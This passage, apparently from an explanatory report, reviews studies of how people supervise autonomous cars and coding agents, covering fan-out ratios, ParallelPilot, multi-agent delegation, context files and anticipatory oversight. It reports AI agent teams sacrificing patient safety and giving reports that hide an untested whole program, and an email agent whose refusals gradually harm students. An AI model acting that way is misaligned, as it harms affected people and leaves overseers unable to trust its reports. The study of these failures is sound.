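The 3,000 vehicles are Waymo's whole fleet, including cars that are parked or charging, while the 70 assistants are only those on duty. The 70 include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, but not the staff who clean, repair and recover cars on site. So the ratio shows how many people Waymo needs to respond to its cars' requests for help. It doesn't measure how many cars one person can watch.

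Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. The real figure is probably lower, because some assistants must be free for the service to answer within seconds.

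Calculating fan-out also requires knowing how often a car requests help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose this. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests isn't material to how well the system drives, since the cars resolve most of them alone. That may be true, but without the number outsiders can't tell whether 43 cars per assistant reflects very independent cars or very busy assistants. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. This shows that its cars now need help with other things, but they might still need it just as often.

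A common pool shortens the queue, because a car waits only if every suitable assistant is busy. But the assistants still have to understand each situation. They see each street scene for the first time and have seconds to interpret it, whereas a developer returning to an agent has at least seen its task before. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin worked under this arrangement, though that may not explain the mistake.

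The companies also protect against slow responses by making waiting safe. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull off the freeway or make a similar maneuver if they ask for help and get no answer. If that works, a long queue causes delays but not a crash. Tesla, by contrast, lets its assistants drive a stranded car directly, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. An assistant who is driving one car can't help another.

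### Several coding agents at once

Software developers now face the same problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents side by side. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and the most each person had run on their own machine ranged from three to eight. One had handed small, separate issues to 20 agents in the cloud. Participants started extra agents mostly to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first.

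All 14 developers found it tiring to keep track of their agents. They discovered agents that had been waiting for an answer without anyone noticing, and one developer couldn't remember what he or she had told an agent to do when returning to it. These problems correspond to the unnoticed waits and recall times in the fan-out formula. Two agents may also edit the same file, a problem that doesn't arise with separate drones.

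ParallelPilot is an interface that Long and colleagues built around existing coding agents to help with all three problems:

- **A planner** examines the tasks and marks those that would change the same file or need another task's result. It proposes which agent should do what and in which order, and the developer can revise the plan.
- **A logger** records each session at three levels of detail, from the raw record to a short summary, so that the developer can quickly find out what has happened.
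- **A dashboard** shows every agent on one screen. An agent's card turns yellow and blinks when it has a question, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tested ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to work on a project of six tickets, or small programming tasks, with ParallelPilot, and 20 minutes for a similar project with only GitHub Copilot and any notes they chose to keep. Long and colleagues varied which tool the developers used first and which project they did with each tool. The last four rows of the table show the developers' own ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

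| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

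Developers completed 63 percent more tickets per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The small rises in the last two rows could be due to chance. A blinking card shows that an agent needs attention, but the developer still has to know the code to judge whether the agent's approach is right.

Some participants thought the tool had made this harder. When they tracked the agents by hand, each visit to a session refreshed their memory of it. With the dashboard they visited less often, and one described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Bainbridge described a similar problem among control room operators. A tool that saves interaction time on routine checks may therefore add some of it back when the developer has to step in.

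The speed gain was also measured in tickets, so it doesn't show whether the software was good. Long and colleagues checked that the reported changes existed in the code, but the developers didn't have to review or merge anything, and the study didn't measure how many errors they let through. Nine of the 16 developers saw no difference between the setups in how easy the output was to verify. Twenty minutes is too short for a developer to forget much, so the study may underestimate the value of the logs. It also tested the three parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

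### Machines that supervise machines

If one person can manage only three agents, she can have each of them manage three more. She then has nine agents working under those three, and still talks only to the three. Another layer would add 27. The supervising agents also take over much of her planning, since she can give them a whole project to divide.

However, her goal then has to pass through more layers of agents. If each handover passes it on correctly 90 percent of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, an agent she instructs herself gets the right goal 90 percent of the time, an agent one layer down 81 percent, and an agent two layers down 73 percent. Reports come back through the same layers, and each layer may leave out something she would have wanted to know. A supervising agent can catch some of these errors by checking the work, but it checks against the goal it received, which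 may already be wrong.

In *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) considered how naval commanders could supervise teams of uncrewed vehicles. In one design they describe, each layer gives the layer below a state to reach and lets it work out how, as Whitney's operator did with a single arm. They noted that commanders must be able to tell when a team's decisions no longer fit their intent, and that this is harder with machines, which do not share their language or education. Even the human officers in Shattuck and Woods's study, who shared both with their commander, matched the commander's intent in only about a third of the unexpected situations.

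A goal can also fail without anyone misunderstanding it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine agents that used the same model. In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not meet both targets, because treating enough of the test patients to meet the first would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

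The teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So how a model behaves alone, or in a team on another job, is a poor predictor of how its teams will behave.

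Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis job to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting statistically for these three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, and it accounted for less of the gap in the news job.

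They then tried to fix the teams. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models.

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 |
| A safety document, written by the project manager for everyone | 15 |
| A safety lead, who could change any file | 26 |
| The document and the lead together | 32 |

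The gain from the group chat was too uncertain to count on, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who also had to make sure the whole program met the safety goal. Teams with a lead went back to testing and fixing. The document alone helped only modestly, and the benefit varied between models. It seems to have worked by making each agent a little more cautious, and it didn't make them test more.

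All the models were Anthropic's. Catching more sepsis cases necessarily cost more money, so the gains show a change in priorities, not a better program overall. Still, a supervisor could easily miss the failure. Each coder can truthfully report that its part works, and the manager can pass on all eight reports, even though nobody has run the whole program on a patient's record.

In a further test, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write consulting proposals and placed an ethics lead outside the chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. A person who supervises through other agents could treat her most important goal the same way. She could write it down herself, give it to one agent with the authority to act on it, and have that agent report directly to her, so that at least this goal is handed over only once.

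## How the supervisor's tasks fit together from one job to the next

A supervisor who corrects a machine can use what she found to fix the current job and to plan the next one differently. Sheridan's five functions form one loop for each of these uses.

### The inner and outer loops

Suppose the supervisor of the lunar arm plans to collect six rocks in a day. She orders the arm to grasp the first one from above, watches, and sees the flat rock slide out of the fingers. She stops the arm and orders it to grasp the rock by its edges. Going from intervening back to teaching is the inner loop, and she may repeat it several times before the rock is in the box.

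At the end of the day she concludes that the fingers slip off flat rocks when reaching from above. The next morning she looks for flat rocks in the pictures, plans to grip them by the edges and allows more time for them. This path from intervening through learning to planning is the outer loop.

A correction in the inner loop saves one rock, but she needs the outer loop to avoid making the same correction on every later job. If two of the six rocks are usually flat and each correction takes four minutes, she loses eight minutes a day until she learns to handle flat rocks slowly. She can also carry a wrong lesson into later jobs through the outer loop. If the rock slipped because it was dusty, she will handle flat rocks slowly for no reason, and dusty round ones will keep falling.

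### From five stages to seven

Park and colleagues compared these loops with the way developers supervise coding agents. Each of their 19 participants brought a task from a real project, such as fixing order errors in a trading system, and worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The participants then drew diagrams of how they supervise, which the researchers combined with their own observations to arrive at seven stages.

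| Sheridan's function | Stages with a coding agent | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, and the first round of teaching | Plan | The agent can act on the written plan directly |
| Monitor | Monitor, wait, review | The agent works long enough for the developer to leave, and she judges the finished work separately |
| Intervene, and later rounds of teaching | Teach, manual fix | She either tells the agent what to correct or corrects it herself |
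| Learn | Update assets | She writes the lesson into files that guide later jobs |

A coding agent reads ordinary language, so the developer can give it her plan without translating it into commands. "The planning itself was the teaching," one participant said. Anything missing from the plan is now also missing from the instructions. Participants went over their plans repeatedly before they let the work start, often asking the agent or a second model to critique them.

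While the agent worked, some participants read its reasoning. Others did something else; one planned the next task and another watched YouTube. (The developers in Long and colleagues' study used this time to start more agents.) The participants treated checking the result as a separate job, whereas Sheridan counted it as part of monitoring. They ran tests, read the changed code and tried the new feature themselves.

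After the review, the developer enters the inner loop, where she sends the agent a correction, waits and reviews again, or makes the change herself when that is quicker than explaining it. If she notices a fundamental problem while the agent is still working, she stops the agent and returns to planning. The inner loop can also make the work worse. One developer in an online discussion described sessions in which the agent built on its earlier assumptions with each fix and drifted from the task.

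Before participants drew their diagrams, Park and colleagues showed them Sheridan's framework and told them not to feel bound by it. The framework may still have influenced how they divided up their work, so the reappearance of planning and monitoring is weak support for Sheridan's division. There is stronger evidence that waiting and review are separate stages, because participants added them to the model they had just seen. The sessions were too short to show much of the outer loop, so the researchers relied on what participants remembered of other jobs for that part.

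### What developers write about

To look beyond these 19 people, Park and colleagues collected 41,757 posts from May 17 to August 17, 2026, on three Reddit developer forums. They removed posts with no comments or an irrelevant label. A language model then discarded posts unrelated to developing software with AI and marked passages about any of the seven stages in the remaining threads. The researchers kept the 102 threads with the most marked passages, which contained 12,912 comments in total. They checked and revised the model's marks in a random 30 of these threads, which left 1,114 excerpts.

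| Stage | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 366 | 33% |
| Update assets | 230 | 21% |
| Plan | 204 | 18% |
| Teach | 127 | 11% |
| Wait | 74 | 7% |
| Monitor | 73 | 7% |
| Manual fix | 40 | 4% |

The excerpt counts don't measure how much time developers spend on each stage. Review has five times as many excerpts as monitoring, but people chose whether to post, and a clever way of reviewing an agent's code makes a good post, while an hour of watching the agent may leave nothing to write about. The selection also favored threads full of working methods. Nor can the counts show that seven is the right number of stages, because the model searched for the seven it had been given.

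The counts show that these developers have a lot to discuss about review. Anthropic's usage records are better evidence that they watch less, because experienced users in those records let more sessions run without approving each action.

### Lessons written into files

In Sheridan's outer loop, the supervisor learned from the job. Developers now also write lessons down for the agent, commonly in a context file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software loads this file at the start of each session. It may describe the project, explain how to run its tests and list its conventions. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file.

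One developer in Park and colleagues' sample has the agent keep a file of every mistake it makes, for use in later sessions. Another, tired of writing the same review comment, built a program to check for the problem. A program is more dependable than a written rule, because a model's output also depends on the rest of its input, and it may not follow the rule in a long session. But a program can only enforce what someone can define exactly, such as running a test after every edit, so an instruction like "Keep the design simple" has to remain a written rule.

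Some developers keep notes for themselves on what a piece of code is for and what they meant to do next, because writing a lesson down for the agent doesn't keep their own knowledge fresh. One of them occasionally rewrites a risky function without the agent, much as Bainbridge wanted control room operators to take manual control now and then.

### Whether the files improve the work

Context files have had little measurable effect on whether agents complete their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. On average, the agents solved 2.4 percent more tasks with the developers' files than with no file, and 2 percent fewer with files that a model had written. Either difference from having no file could be due to chance, though the developers' files did significantly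 better than the model's. Both kinds raised the cost of a task by roughly a fifth.

The files changed what the agents did. The agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the added cost. Many files contain project overviews, but these didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

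In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found that agents that narrowly failed usually had the facts about the project but designed or connected something wrongly, which may explain why following instructions didn't lead to more success. For example, one task required a program to renew its login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would probably have missed a moderate benefit. It had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-percentage-point improvement.

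Telling the agent a fact it can't easily guess may still save time. One of Khatri's projects had a file warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. That result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no gain. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports a broader saving, with a median completion time of 70 seconds instead of 99, though finishing sooner doesn't mean the work was right.

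Files that teach a procedure, called skills, seem to help more. A skill contains instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and examples, and an agent opens it when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills written by people on 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the procedures. These figures probably overstate how much skills help in general, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the skill made no measurable difference.

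When agents wrote their own skills before starting, their success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of these skills contained confidently stated errors, and the agents never opened others. Automatically written skills can work if a program also optimizes them. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) reports success rates of 60.7 percent with skills optimized this way, 56.4 percent with skills written by people and 45.5 percent with none.

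A single project may not offer enough past work for such testing. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) undid past changes in three projects, had an agent make them again, and used the results to improve a guidance file. On a score that compares runs with and without the file, one method of improving it gained 4.9 points and another gained 0.1. Neither gain was distinguishable from the agent's ordinary variation, and the runs cost about $2,000. Yet a maintainer of one project found that the files contained knowledge people gain only by working on that project, mixed with general advice the agent didn't need. On two current problems, the agent finished with either file in less than half the time it took without one.

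In an earlier version of that experiment, the tasks came from different points in a project's history, so the resulting files described modules that no longer existed. The agent followed this outdated advice and failed. A developer who adds a line to such a file after every mistake therefore also has to delete lines when the project changes.

These experiments mostly measure what an agent achieves alone, but the developers on Reddit wrote their files to avoid repeating corrections. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, developer-written files added about 15 cents to a Claude Code task that cost $1.15. If a developer's time costs a dollar a minute, the file covers its cost by saving her nine seconds per task. It could easily do that without changing the success rate, but someone would have to measure her time to find out.

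### The case for deciding in advance

Plans and context files both let the supervisor shape the agent's work before it acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that much of the supervisor's control has to move to this stage. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers dozens of her emails an hour. She gains little by delegating if she approves every reply, but if she only reviews the overall pattern later, she may discover harm too late to prevent it. They conclude that she should set the conditions for the agent's work before the agent starts.

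They call these conditions a normative agenda. It states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The group leader might let the agent decline meetings, forbid it to forward unpublished manuscripts, ask it to favor her students, and have it consult her about unfamiliar requests. After each period of work she inspects what happened and revises the agenda, as in Sheridan's outer loop.

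A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up gradually. The agent might decline one student's request because the time is taken and another's because it came at short notice. Each refusal looks reasonable, so the person might well approve them all, even though after a week the students have lost most of their supervision.

The argument is weaker as a case against checking during the work. A supervisor can choose from many schedules between approving everything and waiting for the final pattern. Jobs went faster with the scheduled checks that Zhou and colleagues tested than with a single check at the end, so a few interruptions need not defeat the purpose of delegating. Baum and colleagues leave room for such checks, since they want the agenda to specify when the agent must call the supervisor in. They also concede that the method takes time and attention,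 and that agendas and inspection records can make it look as if someone is in control when nobody is.

### When the requirements appear during the work

Controlling an agent in advance is hardest when the supervisor doesn't yet know what she wants. A participant in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the agent's guesses become visible only in review. Sheridan had said much the same about goals in general. Some forum users reported that a thorough plan let an agent finish in one pass, but that study didn't measure whether more planning leads to less correction.

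The email example has the same difficulty. The group leader may discover how much she cares about her students' requests only when she sees a week of refusals. A rule for handing doubtful decisions back to her wouldn't have helped, because no single refusal looked doubtful, and she couldn't ask for a warning about a pattern she hadn't thought of. Baum and colleagues accept this and rely on inspection to reveal such unstated wishes. The first agenda is therefore partly an experiment, and as in Wiener's bottle factory, the sooner she looks, the less harm a mistake does.

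A developer can shorten the loop in the same way. Suppose she wants a dashboard for a support team that can't say which figures it needs until it has used one. If she writes a complete plan and the agent builds for five hours, the team may reject the layout that everything else depends on. Instead, she could ask for one rough page, which gives her far less to review and may waste only half an hour of the agent's work if the team rejects it. She then plans the next page using the team's feedback.

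The supervisor can settle the agent's limits in advance more easily than her goal. Before she knows which figures belong on the dashboard, she can decide that the agent must not change customer records or send data outside the company, and withhold the permissions it would need to do either.
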